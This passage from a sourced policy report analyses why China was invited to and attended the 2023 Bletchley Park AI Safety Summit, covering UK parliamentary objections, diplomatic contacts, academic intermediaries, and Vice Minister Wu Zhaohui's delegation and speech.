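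But an agreement that can be broken without penalty also gives little reason to expect good behaviour. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, did not address this when she reported to the Commons on 9 November. She said sceptics had predicted that China would not attend, sign or agree to keep collaborating, and that it had done all three. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023) records her calling the first global agreement alone a "watershed moment". But Truss had predicted what China would do after signing, and one week was too short to test that.

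Alex Petropoulos gave a better reply shortly before the summit in *Without China onside, Sunak's global AI safety summit will be pointless*, where he compared excluding China to "disinviting the Soviets from the nuclear arms talks". The comparison shows that governments can usefully negotiate with states they distrust. However, the major nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow included ways to check compliance, which the Bletchley Declaration lacked.

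Petropoulos also questioned whether the West could rely on restricting China's access to chips instead. He estimated that developers were using existing chips about 2.5 times more efficiently each year. At that rate, a model that needed 1,000 advanced chips to train would need only 64 three years later. His estimate gave a figure to support the GovAI workshop's point that export controls would probably only delay China. However, it applies to a model of fixed ability. Developers with more chips would benefit from the same gains, so the controls could still preserve a Western lead.

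### Would a seat make Beijing look respectable?

Truss and Duncan Smith also objected that inviting China's government, which used technology to repress people, would make it look like a responsible authority on AI. Alton told the Lords how surveillance cameras from the Chinese company Hikvision had been used against the Uyghurs in Xinjiang, and said he had raised the matter more than 25 times since January 2020.

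One reply is that China had little status left to gain. It was already a permanent member of the UN Security Council and had the world's second-largest economy, as Sunak reminded MPs in September (Hansard, 2023). His spokesman had also called China authoritarian on the day the government confirmed the invitation, so Britain was hardly endorsing its system. China was also absent from the restricted session, which marked it as a participant but not a trusted partner.

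None of this fully answers the critics. The summit's agenda mostly left out governments' use of existing AI against their own citizens. According to Donelan, the countries at Bletchley Park agreed on the protection of human rights, privacy and data. China could endorse that wording without changing anything in Xinjiang, and the text's non-binding status made this easier. To the critics, Petropoulos's advice to "treat China as an equal" would have made the problem worse.

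Chinese state media did take the invitation as recognition. *AI summit not a tool to dictate high-tech rules* (Zhang, 2023), a column in the state-owned China Daily, said that nine of the ten institutions publishing the most AI papers were Chinese and that Britain therefore could not "be faulted" for inviting China. One column is weak evidence that China gained prestige, but it used the invitation much as the critics had feared.

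### Could the delegation gather intelligence?

Seely's worry that China would learn what others were doing was the most practical of the objections. A report on China published earlier in 2023 by Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees the intelligence agencies, gave it some support. The passages of the report that Alton read to the Lords describe a "whole-of-state" approach, in which companies, universities and ordinary citizens could be drawn into espionage, willingly or not. On that view, vetting the officials in a delegation would not be enough to prevent spying.

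The restricted session answered this objection better than it answered the others. Clifford told MPs that testing models for national security risks was "quite intrusive" and that the organisers had decided early on that they could never appropriately discuss it with China. The meetings China joined covered general approaches to risk, and the government published its main discussion paper beforehand. A Chinese delegate could still have learned which officials mattered, where allies disagreed and what worried them most. Any international conference carries that risk, and Britain could reduce it only by limiting what people said at the meetings.

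### Were China's aims for AI too different?

Truss thought Beijing's interest in AI as a means of control ruled out any useful agreement. Seely accepted much of her premise but thought Britain should talk to China anyway. He expected "an open society approach" and a closed one to compete for influence over countries such as India, and he feared that bad rulers would use AI to detect dissent before it happened.

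The best reply is that two governments can want different things from AI and still fear some of the same accidents. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American research institute, later wrote that nobody wants a powerful AI system to lie to its developers, least of all one built into military systems or critical infrastructure. A government that prizes control has a particular reason to dislike a system it cannot control. Clifford noted that Chinese rules for AI companies were already much stricter than Western ones, partly because a state without free speech needs to restrict its models more tightly. This supports Truss's description of Beijing's motives, but it also means that China could restrain its developers.

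The reply holds for loss of control and terrorists' use of AI, but not for surveillance, censorship or military competition. Even on the shared dangers, Clifford said, the organisers "had to keep the declaration relatively high-level". The general wording made agreement with China possible by leaving most of the differences that troubled Truss unresolved.

### How much did the criticism change?

Sunak kept the invitation against the critics' wishes, and China attended. In *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government concluded soon afterwards that the prime minister appeared "to have ridden out the controversy". Gill noted that Elon Musk had called China's involvement "essential", but thought it odd for a prime minister to seek Musk's approval for the decision. He judged the summit a success within narrow aims, though he was writing more about Sunak's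 political fortunes than about whether the critics were right.

By the time Donelan made her statement on 9 November, the Commons had largely lost interest in China's invitation. She said that some MPs had "understandably" questioned it and that she did not dismiss their concerns, but no one who spoke after her attacked China's presence. Clark praised the government for getting the United States, the EU and China to agree a text, and most of the other questions concerned legislation, jobs, the creative industries and the exclusion of the devolved governments. Stephen Doughty, a Labour MP, asked how Britain was assessing hostile states' use of AI as a weapon, but he did not name China.

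The criticism may have had more effect on how the government presented the invitation. Ministers repeatedly mentioned their security measures alongside it, and Britain did not publicise the Chinese vice minister's presence on the second day. Kontan's *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting*, which carries a Reuters report, says Britain declined to explain why China was missing from that day's senior meeting. One possible reason for this silence is embarrassment at home, though no official has said so.

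## What persuaded Beijing to attend, and how much did academic go-betweens matter?

Beijing most likely attended because it wanted a part in setting international rules on AI and had little to lose by coming. British diplomats helped by staying in contact through a tense autumn and by offering China more than one day at the summit. Academic go-betweens are scholars and policy researchers outside government who carry ideas, assurances or introductions between officials of two countries. Several who were working on AI safety in 2023 helped make the subject respectable in China, and at least one went to Bletchley Park, but no public evidence shows that any of them persuaded the Chinese government to accept the invitation.

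No Chinese official appears to have publicly explained how the government decided to attend. The evidence for each explanation therefore comes from the timing of events, press reports, commentary in state media and what the people involved have said about their own work.

### When Beijing decided

Britain had invited China by mid-September. On 17 September, *UK continued hyping of 'China spies' farce exposed Sunak admin's weakness* (2023), an article in the nationalist state-run newspaper Global Times, cited a Guardian report that Downing Street had already sent the invitation.

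Beijing took at least five weeks to accept formally. Chen and Goh reported for Reuters on 30 October that China had accepted "last week", and Dowden confirmed the acceptance on the morning of 26 October, so the formal reply probably came between 23 and 26 October.

The two governments may have reached an informal understanding earlier. DailyAI, a trade news site, reported around mid-October that officials from both countries had confirmed China's participation, but also that the Chinese government had not commented directly, so the confirmation from Beijing is doubtful.

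Nothing after mid-September could have caused the invitation, and nothing after 26 October could have caused Beijing's acceptance.

### Official diplomacy

According to Chen and Goh, relations between Britain and China had reached their lowest point in decades under Boris Johnson, whose government restricted some Chinese investment and criticised the crackdown in Hong Kong. Officials were trying to repair relations before Cleverly went to Beijing. In late June 2023, Wu Hongbo, China's special representative for European affairs, visited London and met Sunak's deputy national security adviser and a senior Foreign Office official. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2023) reported that the two sides agreed to increase communication.

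By July, officials were also discussing AI. China's Ministry of Science and Technology's *Deputy Director-General Xu Jie Meets Director-General Kumar Iyer* (2023) records a meeting on 13 July between Xu, an official in the ministry's international department, and Iyer, the Foreign Office's director-general for economics, science and technology. Iyer said Britain looked forward to working with China on AI, climate change and healthcare. Xu hoped to reconvene a joint committee on scientific cooperation. The summit does not appear in the ministry's account, but the ministry later sent Wu Zhaohui to Bletchley Park. Britain therefore had a working contact on AI at the ministry almost seven weeks before Cleverly's visit.

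On 30 August, Cleverly said in Beijing that isolating China would be a mistake. China Daily's *Sunak government politicizing AI if it hosts summit without Beijing's full participation* (2023), an editorial in a state-owned newspaper, described his trip as an effort to repair ties and prepare for a meeting at the G20 summit in Delhi. Sunak and Premier Li Qiang held that meeting on 10 September, but it went less well. The editorial complained that Sunak had spent considerable time on alleged Chinese interference in British democracy. It also hinted that someone had timed the parliamentary researcher's arrest to spoil the meeting, though police had made the arrest in March. The meeting kept the two leaders in contact but seems unlikely to have made Beijing keener to attend.

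Black and Clifford did most of the persuading in the roughly seven weeks between the start of their talks with other countries and China's formal acceptance. In late September Dowden told the Financial Times that he had held "positive conversations" about China's involvement.

DailyAI reported that Black and Clifford also visited Beijing to outline the summit's goals. If so, the visit is the clearest sign that Britain actively sought China's attendance rather than just sending an invitation. But DailyAI is a secondary source, and it did not date the trip or name the people they met. The visit may have helped persuade Beijing to attend, or it may have settled practical details with a government that already planned to.

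The two sides had to agree who would attend and for how long. One of Chen and Goh's anonymous sources said that Britain had initially invited Xi Jinping himself, and that there had been "a big discussion" over whether to invite any Chinese officials. Beijing eventually sent a vice minister. Britain also seems to have improved its offer. Reports in mid-September mentioned one day of attendance, but by mid-October DailyAI expected China to attend on both days.

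Britain appears to have given way to secure China's attendance, although Clifford told MPs that the organisers had extended the programme for practical reasons. Both explanations could be true, and either way Beijing accepted better terms than those its newspapers had attacked.

Chen and Goh presented China's acceptance as another sign of a thaw. They noted that senior British civil servants and former officials were visiting China more often, and that Tony Blair had met Foreign Minister Wang Yi in Beijing in October, when China wanted better ties with the Labour party before an expected election. A thaw would make Beijing more willing to accept British invitations in general, but it does not explain why China wanted to attend this meeting during a public row about spying.

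Singer (2024), in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*, gave Britain's position more weight. He argued that Britain was well placed to act as a bridge between Washington and Beijing, and noted that Chinese leaders had since repeatedly praised Bletchley's role in AI governance. Their praise suggests that they were glad to have gone, but because it came after the summit, it reveals little about why they went. Britain could also offer China a meeting with American officials outside the United States, which the United States probably could not have offered in October 2023.

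### What China stood to gain

Chinese state media reacted angrily in September to reports of a one-day invitation. They objected to the terms but did not dismiss the summit itself. Cui Hongjian, a professor at Beijing Foreign Studies University, told Global Times that China could refuse to take part if Britain imposed such a "discriminative restriction". He thought Britain would harm its own interests, because the summit would lose its appeal without China. Li Guanjie, a researcher in Shanghai, said some Chinese companies might stay away out of fear for their safety amid the talk of spies. Global Times also cited a poll for The Mail on Sunday in which more people supported inviting China than opposed it.

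In an editorial the next day, China Daily called the idea of a Chinese delegation waiting for decisions by "like-minded" countries "ludicrous" and told the British government to invite China "as a full participant". It warned that the summit would otherwise just help Washington enforce its own rules on AI. It blamed American objections for China's limited place but offered no evidence.

These newspapers' position makes most sense if Beijing wanted to attend. A government with no interest in the summit could have ignored the offer to attend for one day or used it as an excuse to decline. However, the newspapers do not make Chinese policy, and threatening to stay away is an ordinary way to bargain.

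The nearest thing to a stated Chinese reason appeared in a Global Times editorial on the morning the summit opened. *Do not interpret China's participation in global AI safety summit narrowly* (2023) attributed the decision to a belief that taking part was "necessary", and said that talk of a thaw with Britain missed the point. It called for a basic global consensus on AI so that AI would not become "a new tool of hegemony for some major countries". It also cited China's opposition, in its Global AI Governance Initiative, to exclusive groups and to technological monopolies that obstruct other countries' development of AI.

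This reasoning fits China's situation. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) note in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a Carnegie Endowment study drawing on dozens of interviews, that China did not belong to the main Western forums on AI and would have preferred to discuss the subject at the United Nations. Bletchley Park was a second-best option, where China would have less influence than at the UN but could comment on a text that the United States and the European Union would also sign. If it stayed away, the others would probably write the text without it.

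The summit also gave China an early chance to promote its new initiative. Xi announced it on 18 October, and Beijing formally accepted the British invitation about a week later. *Chinese vice science minister leads delegation to AI Summit in UK* (2023), from the state-run international channel CGTN, reported that the delegation would promote the initiative at Bletchley Park. Beijing could now bring its own proposals instead of only responding to British ones.

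The initiative probably made attending the summit more useful to Beijing, but it may not have been decisive. Xi had already launched it at the Belt and Road Forum, a large diplomatic event of China's own, so Beijing did not need Britain to publicise it. No source shows that officials timed the initiative for the summit or delayed their reply until the initiative was ready.

Chinese leaders were also somewhat concerned about the risks themselves. In a podcast from the Carnegie Council (which is separate from the Carnegie Endowment), Kwan Yee Ng of the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI pointed to an April 2023 meeting of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership. The official summary called for attention to the development of artificial general intelligence and for preventing its risks. Two years earlier, the science ministry had published ethical norms that called for AI always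 to remain under human control. But Singer and colleagues found that the government's immediate priorities in 2023 were economic growth and control over AI output. Some experts were sincerely worried about catastrophe, and official documents reflected that concern, but it was probably not enough on its own to persuade Beijing to send a vice minister to England.

Bill Drexel, of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, suggested less idealistic motives to Henshall and Gordon (2023). Joining safety talks might at least give China time to work on its own AI. He also thought China might favour strict international rules if its leaders believed export controls had put American capabilities out of reach, because such rules could slow American developers. Clifford, too, thought that falling behind had made China more willing to talk. Neither man had direct evidence of what Chinese leaders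 were thinking.

Washington tightened its chip controls on 17 October, and the Chinese foreign ministry accused it of violating the principles of competition and a market economy. Beijing then accepted the British invitation within ten days. This timing makes goodwill towards the West an unlikely main reason for attending. The tightening gave Beijing more reason to attend if it wanted to argue against such controls in front of other countries, and Drexel heard an allusion to them in Wu's speech at the summit.

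Attending also carried little risk for Beijing, because the summit would produce nothing binding and a vice minister could take part without committing Xi's prestige. Chinese commentators expected little from it. In Global Times' *UK inviting China to AI summit shows Beijing's indispensable significance* (2023), published the day before the opening, Shen Yi of Fudan University predicted that Western countries would give little attention to any declaration afterwards, and said China could hold a more influential summit of its own. Qin An, of the China Society of Police Law, expected rivalry among the major powers to overshadow any consensus. China attended despite such scepticism, since a disappointing summit would mainly hurt Sunak.

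Self-interest therefore explains more of the evidence than the thaw does. It accounts for China's anger at being offered only partial attendance, its acceptance so soon after the chip controls, and its cautious choice of representative. British diplomacy still mattered, because China might well have stayed away, as it had threatened, if Britain had kept its offer to one day.

### Who were the go-betweens?

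Academics often carry policy ideas to Chinese leaders, and some advise them directly, according to Singer and colleagues. Tsinghua University in Beijing is particularly important for AI because its staff combine technical knowledge, government connections and foreign contacts. Scholars may therefore have helped to bring China to Bletchley Park.

In July 2023, Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, briefed the UN Security Council on AI at a meeting Britain convened as council president. He warned that advanced AI might cause human extinction. The meeting took place two months before China was invited to the summit, though Singer and colleagues misdate it in a footnote to October, after the invitation. British diplomats could see from the briefing that a scientist at a leading state institution was willing to discuss extreme risks in front of governments. No published account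 describes him discussing the summit with the British or Chinese government.

Fu Ying was better placed for quiet diplomacy. She was a former vice minister of foreign affairs and could presumably reach people in the ministry. The centre she led at Tsinghua had for years held track two dialogues on AI and national security, but these were with American think tanks, and nothing published connects Fu with the British invitation.

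Separate talks took place in Geneva in July and October 2023. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*, which summarises a Financial Times report, describes meetings between the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic, the Canadian company Cohere, and experts from Tsinghua and other Chinese state institutions. A participant said the organisers had first briefed the White House and British and Chinese officials. According to Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'*, the Shaikh Group, a mediation organisation, led the talks, and participants discussed policy proposals linked to the Security Council meeting and the British summit. The Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part.

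The best-known meeting of scientists was at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, in October. Its conveners were Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and two Tsinghua professors, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin. Bengio and Yao had both won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and Zhang was a former president of Baidu. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), one aim of the meeting was to "inform intergovernmental processes". Zeng Yi and Zhang HongJiang, chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, signed the resulting statement.

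The group had connections with the British debate too. One signatory, Sana Khareghani, had run the British government's Office for AI. Another, Fynn Heide of GovAI, was the meeting's press contact and had argued that the summit could influence China for the better. On the day the statement appeared, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) published *International AI safety dialogues*, which advises organisers of such events and calls them "a promising way to reduce large-scale risks from advanced AI systems". The people behind Ditchley clearly hoped to influence governments, but that does not show they influenced this decision.

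Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin also co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) with Bengio, Hinton and colleagues. The paper called for governments to regulate the most advanced systems. Two other Chinese scholars, Xue Lan of Tsinghua and Gao Qiqi of the East China University of Political Science and Law, were co-authors. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #4* notes that both sat on an expert committee of the science ministry, which led China's delegation.

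The timing rules out several of these activities as causes of the invitation or the acceptance:

| Contact or publication | Date in 2023 | Before Britain's invitation? | Before China's acceptance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on extinction risk, with Chinese signatories | May | Yes | Yes |
| Zeng Yi's Security Council briefing | July | Yes | Yes |
| First Geneva talks | July | Yes | Yes |
| Second Geneva talks | October | No | Unknown |
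| Ditchley Park meeting | October | No | Probably |
| Concordia AI's report on AI safety in China | 23 October | No | Same week |
| Joint paper by Bengio, Yao and others | 26 October | No | No |

Ditchley is the most important case. The conveners met about a month after Britain had invited China, so they cannot have secured the invitation. They could in principle have influenced Beijing's reply, but only through private conversations, because China had already accepted by the time they published their statement on 31 October.

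### What could they have contributed?

Go-betweens could have helped by arguing for the invitation, passing messages, reassuring Beijing, supplying participants, or making AI safety a respectable subject in China. The evidence is strong for some of these and almost non-existent for others.

#### Arguing for the invitation

Several researchers argued for inviting China, but there is little evidence that they changed the outcome. Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, told the Carnegie Council that his organisation "made a public case" for including China during the summer of 2023, while people in Britain were debating the question. Concordia AI thought the summit should discuss the risks of frontier models and try to agree a shared statement. The governments later signed one, but many others had wanted the same thing, and Tse did not claim that officials had acted on his advice.

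Concordia AI published its largest contribution to the debate, the English-language report *State of AI Safety in China*, on 23 October, more than a month after Britain sent the invitation. The report was more than 150 pages long, three times the expected length. Tse said Chinese experts followed European legislation and OpenAI's safety research daily, while their foreign counterparts often knew very little about work in China. The report was meant to correct this imbalance. It came too late to affect the invitation, but it could still have helped ministers defend their decision.

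Tse's report was also aimed at foreigners. He confirmed in the podcast that its core aim was to inform people outside China in the hope of making cooperation easier. That work is relevant to why London invited China, but hardly at all to why Beijing accepted.

#### Passing messages

The evidence that go-betweens carried messages about the summit is circumstantial. The Geneva talks are the most likely channel, because the organisers briefed British and Chinese officials and held their first meeting before the invitation. If the participants discussed proposals for the summit, they may have told Beijing what Britain hoped to achieve and London what China might accept. However, neither Il Sole 24 Ore nor Asia Business Daily reports that anyone discussed China's attendance, and both were summarising other journalists' work.

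Such messages were also less necessary because the British and Chinese governments were speaking to each other directly in the autumn of 2023. Britain had an embassy in Beijing, a contact in the science ministry and two representatives of the prime minister working on the summit. A scholar might still have conveyed something that officials preferred not to put in writing.

#### Reassuring Beijing

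Evidence that scientists reassured Beijing is weaker still. The worries in Chinese state media were that China would get a token place and that an American-led group would write the rules. Only British officials could address the first, because they controlled the programme. Scientists might have eased the second a little by vouching that their Western colleagues took the dangers seriously and were not using them as a pretext to hold China back.

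The Ditchley statement would have suited that purpose. Its signatories called AI safety "a global public good", gave responsibility to the governments of all the leading AI nations and proposed the same duties for developers everywhere. A Chinese official might have trusted this message more from Yao or Zhang Ya-Qin than from a British diplomat. But there is no public evidence that either man reported on the meeting to the government before it accepted the invitation, or that anyone in Beijing was waiting to hear from them.

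#### Supplying participants

Tse attended the summit, and Concordia AI reported that people from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Alibaba and Tencent did too. The organisers could therefore draw on Chinese experts who already knew the subject, some of whom also knew the foreign researchers working on it.

This is a modest form of influence. Chen and Goh described the academy and the two companies as joining Wu, so the government may have chosen them after it had decided to attend. Their presence made China's part in the discussions more substantial, but it does not show that they led Beijing to attend.

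#### Making the subject respectable

The go-betweens most likely contributed to China's attendance slowly and indirectly. Xue Lan had chaired the advisory body that published the science ministry's ethical norms in 2021. The May statement on extinction risk and Zeng Yi's briefing in July then showed that senior Chinese scientists could raise such dangers abroad without apparent trouble at home. By the time Britain proposed a summit on losing control of AI, the ministry had been familiar with that risk for at least two years. Officials could treat it as an issue on which China already had a position rather than as a Western invention.

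There is moderately good evidence that scholars had prepared the ground in this way, but weaker evidence that their work influenced Beijing's decision to attend. Singer and colleagues trace Chinese concern about catastrophic risk to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s, and describe how people like them later built a network to represent China in international talks on AI safety. But they conclude that the government probably backed this network mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions. If the same was true in 2023, the scholars made it easier for Beijing to attend but did not give it the main reason to.

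According to Singer and colleagues, the inclusion of prominent Chinese figures at Bletchley Park also helped make AI safety a legitimate policy subject in China. The summit may have raised the scholars' standing at least as much as the scholars helped secure China's attendance. Singer and colleagues attribute the invitation to a British calculation and do not credit the scholars with Beijing's acceptance, even though their study is largely about what the scholars achieved. That omission is some evidence that the scholars did not persuade Beijing, but it cannot rule out a conversation that nobody mentioned to the researchers.

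### Did the Chinese scientists have official clearance?

Henshall and Gordon date the joint paper to 26 October, the day Dowden confirmed that China had accepted. Drexel told them the paper had surprised some observers, because the Chinese authorities do not usually welcome petitions and demands. He found it interesting that it appeared alongside a high-profile summit, and said he "wouldn't be surprised" if the Chinese authors had cleared their plans with some officials.

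Drexel presented this as conjecture. It is somewhat plausible because Xue and Gao were advising the science ministry and could have asked it for permission. But Chinese academics had already signed the statement on extinction risk in May, before Britain announced the summit, so signing a warning about AI in October was not new. Yao was also eminent enough that he may not have needed permission.

If Drexel was right, the clearance would show that officials were comfortable with the subject at about the time they accepted the invitation, but not that the scientists had persuaded them. The paper could instead be a result of Beijing's decision, since a government that had already decided to attend would have had good reason to let its best-known experts speak.

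### What the Carnegie Endowment claimed

A week after the summit, the Carnegie Endowment's president, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, described Carnegie's behind-the-scenes work in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* (2023). He wrote that institutions such as his could "broker diplomatic breakthroughs where connective tissue is otherwise lacking", but the help he listed was on policy rather than on bringing governments together. Carnegie staff had argued for an international panel of experts and for testing advanced models before release, and had advised on how to set up an AI institute.

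He did not say that Carnegie had approached Beijing or helped to secure its attendance, and he credited Britain with having "enticed" China to take part. He had every reason to mention such a success in the article, so the omission is some evidence against a large role for Carnegie, though not conclusive, because a useful intermediary may keep quiet to protect its contacts. He also listed China among the countries that had agreed to testing before release, but Britain's safety testing statement does not name China, so his account needs to be treated with care.

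### What would show a decisive role?

Evidence that a go-between was decisive would have to show that Beijing was undecided or inclined to refuse, that a particular person intervened before about 26 October, and that this changed officials' minds. A record of a meeting would not be enough, since officials meet many people whose advice they do not need.

British records could establish part of this. The most useful would be Black and Clifford's notes from Beijing, the embassy's reports to London between August and October, and any messages in which officials asked a scholar to approach the Chinese government. It would be especially valuable to find a telegram reporting that Beijing would probably decline, followed by another explaining what had changed. The records might equally show that China had always meant to come and was negotiating only over its place in the programme.

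Chinese records would be better still, because Beijing made the decision. A submission from the science ministry or the Foreign Ministry to senior leaders might set out the reasons for attending and name the experts whom officials consulted. It might also show whether Xue, Fu or Yao recommended acceptance. The Chinese government is unlikely to publish such a document soon.

Testimony could fill some of the gap. Clifford and Black could say whether they relied on anyone outside government to reach Beijing, and the Chinese scholars could say whether officials asked for their views on the invitation. Anyone's claim about their own importance would need support from someone who wouldn't share the credit, preferably on the other side of the exchange. If a British official and a Chinese official agreed on the go-between, the message and the date, their accounts would be far stronger evidence than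 anything now public.

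## Who came from China, and what did they say?

Wu Zhaohui, a computer scientist who had been vice minister of science and technology for about a year, led China's delegation to Bletchley Park. In his speech at the opening plenary on 1 November 2023, he said that AI must stay under human control and that countries should test it according to its risks. He also asked for equal rights to develop AI, open release of the technology and a larger voice for developing countries. Nearly all of this repeated the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping had announced two weeks earlier.

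### Wu Zhaohui and his ministry

Wu was 56 and had made his career at Zhejiang University, where he took his doctorate and was president from 2015 to 2022. His research covered several branches of AI, including "cyborg intelligence", the combination of biological and machine intelligence. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *WU Zhaohui* (2024) lists a national prize for invention, membership of the academy and alternate membership of the Communist Party's Central Committee. Alternates attend the committee's meetings but cannot vote. Wu could follow the technical discussion better than most politicians at the summit, but he was not senior enough to set Chinese policy.

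His ministry's main job was to promote Chinese science. Under a March 2023 Party plan, it began reporting directly to the Party, and it kept charge of a major fund for basic research, according to South China Morning Post's *China names new science ministry chief to help lead hi-tech self-reliance drive*. At a Beijing forum a few months after the summit, Wu said the government had always treated integrating AI with the economy as an important goal, according to China Development Research Foundation's *人工智能发展与治理专题研讨会* (2024), a record of the session.

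The ministry also helped regulate AI research. In October 2023, it and nine other departments issued final rules on ethics reviews in science, which Concordia AI described in its newsletter. Institutions doing AI research in ethically sensitive fields would need a review committee of at least seven members. Before development began, outside experts would also have to review some applications, including highly autonomous decision-making systems that posed risks to safety or health, a category that could cover much of advanced AI. Concordia AI noted that most other Chinese rules did not cover the research stage, and that the new rules' effect would depend heavily on enforcement. Another body, the Cyberspace Administration of China, was chiefly responsible for regulating chatbot content.

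Wu had spoken about advanced AI on 9 June, two days after Sunak announced the summit, in a keynote at the Beijing Zhiyuan Conference. *Brain-Computer Intelligence and Human-Computer Collaboration are Important Directions for AI Development*, a Chinese newspaper report translated by the American think tank CSIS, gives the highlights. Wu said that ChatGPT had hastened the era of general AI and was leading a new industrial revolution. He expected hybrid work by people and machines to disrupt creative and intellectual jobs, and he thought countries with advantages in computing power, algorithms and data might control future development. He also expected new forms of intelligence to emerge, including "superintelligence", which would become more valuable and more disruptive.

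The newspaper's highlights include no warning about losing control of such systems, though Wu mentioned "opportunities and challenges" and ended by calling for international cooperation and "open sharing". On this evidence, he took the prospect of very powerful AI seriously but talked about it mostly as an economic opportunity.

### Why a vice minister of science?

Wu ranked well below the senior American and European representatives. The United States sent Vice President Kamala Harris and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, and the European Union sent Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. One of Reuters' sources said Britain had first invited Xi himself. If so, China sent someone several ranks below him.

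The gap in rank suggests caution, though not necessarily a snub. South China Morning Post's *China, US and EU agree to work together on artificial intelligence safety* (2023), which carries a Reuters report, described a Chinese vice minister's presence among American and European leaders as a first for Western efforts on AI safety. In February 2026, Beijing sent another vice minister of science, Chen Jiachang, to the AI summit in India, according to Tsinghua I-AIIG's *I-AIIG Attends AI Impact Summit 2026 Working Group Meetings and Side Events* (2026). But it sent a vice premier to the Paris summit in 2025, so it could have sent someone more senior in 2023.

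The choice of ministry may be more revealing than the choice of rank. By sending a science official, Beijing presented the summit as a matter of technology and international cooperation rather than security or the control of information. The Foreign Office had already discussed AI with the science ministry in July. But Huanqiu's *首个全球性AI声明*, a Chinese news article on the declaration, says that Foreign Ministry representatives also accompanied Wu, without naming them or giving their number.

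### The other Chinese participants

The UK government's published list of confirmed attendees includes the Chinese government and four other Chinese organisations: the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Concordia AI, Alibaba and Tencent. Those four made up under five per cent of the 86 entries for academia, civil society and industry. The list includes no Chinese university, not even Tsinghua, whose professors had played a large part in talks with Western scientists that autumn. Baidu, which made China's best-known rival to ChatGPT, is also missing.

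The British list names no individuals, but other records identify two. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who had briefed the UN Security Council in July, chaired a roundtable on the first day. Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng* says he works at the academy's Institute of Automation and serves on the UN's high-level advisory body on AI. He is also a board member of China's national committee on AI governance, so he was only partly independent as a scientist.

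Brian Tse attended for Concordia AI. Singapore Conference on AI's *Brian TSE* (2025) describes Concordia AI as a social enterprise and Tse as a former J.P. Morgan investment banker who is also a policy affiliate of GovAI. Participants at a GovAI workshop had discussed inviting China. Concordia AI later wrote that Tse gave other attendees at Bletchley Park copies of its new report on AI safety in China. The published accounts do not identify the people who represented Alibaba and Tencent.

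### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Wu came to promote Xi's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023), which Concordia AI called China's most comprehensive document yet on international AI governance. The initiative is a set of proposals with no legal force, technical thresholds or deadlines.

It calls for all countries to have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their "size, strength, or social system". It also calls for them to share knowledge and make AI technologies available to the public under open-source terms. China opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold other countries back, and objects to technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain.

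Other provisions deal with safety and misuse:

- Countries should work together to stop terrorists, extremists and organised criminals from misusing AI.
- Major countries in particular should be prudent about military uses.
- A system of testing and assessment should sort AI by level of risk.
- Developers should make AI easier to explain and predict, and keep it under human control.
- Nobody should use AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another country's internal affairs.

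The initiative also covers privacy, discrimination and ethics, in terms few governments would dispute. It favours making decisions gradually and by consensus, with a larger role for developing countries. It supports discussions "within the United Nations framework" on a new international body to govern AI. Concordia AI thought it unclear what sort of body China had in mind, but expected Beijing to seek strong representation for developing countries in it.

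Beijing's summary of the initiative had a different emphasis from the full text. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) listed the core components on the day of the announcement, including equality among countries, opposition to exclusive groups, testing by risk level, a role for the UN and help for developing countries. The spokesperson wanted AI to be "controllable" but did not repeat the full text's line about human control.

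The summit was part of a wider campaign to promote the initiative. China's ambassador to the UN had already sent it to the secretary-general (United Nations, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023). SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, reported that during the week of the summit a senior official of the Cyberspace Administration told participants at a standards meeting in China to promote it "across various platforms and occasions". Chen presented it in India more than two years after the summit.

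### Wu's speech at the opening plenary

Wu shared the stage with Raimondo and Michelle Donelan. According to Huanqiu, Matt Clifford called Wu's appearance with Raimondo an extraordinary moment. British newspapers wrote of a rare show of global unity. Raimondo's department had tightened the chip controls on China only two weeks earlier.

In her remarks, Raimondo praised American leadership on safety, including American companies' voluntary commitments, and said the United States would set up an AI safety institute. She wanted more shared research and "policy alignment across the globe". Donelan told CNBC that Chinese officials' attendance was a "massive" gesture, and compared AI to climate change, where countries acting alone would not have the desired effect (NBC DFW's *China says it will back global consensus on AI amid tech clash* (2023)).

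Reporters quoted Wu from an official translation, and their versions differ slightly, so too much should not hang on single words.

#### Human control and technological risk

Wu's most widely reported line was "We should ensure that AI always remains under human control", the basis for RTHK's headline *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023). It directly addressed the summit's central worry and closely followed the wording of the initiative, which places the duty on the organisations that develop AI. Neither text specifies how a developer could show that a system was under control, or what should happen if it could not. Wu therefore publicly accepted the goal on China's behalf without committing the country to a method.

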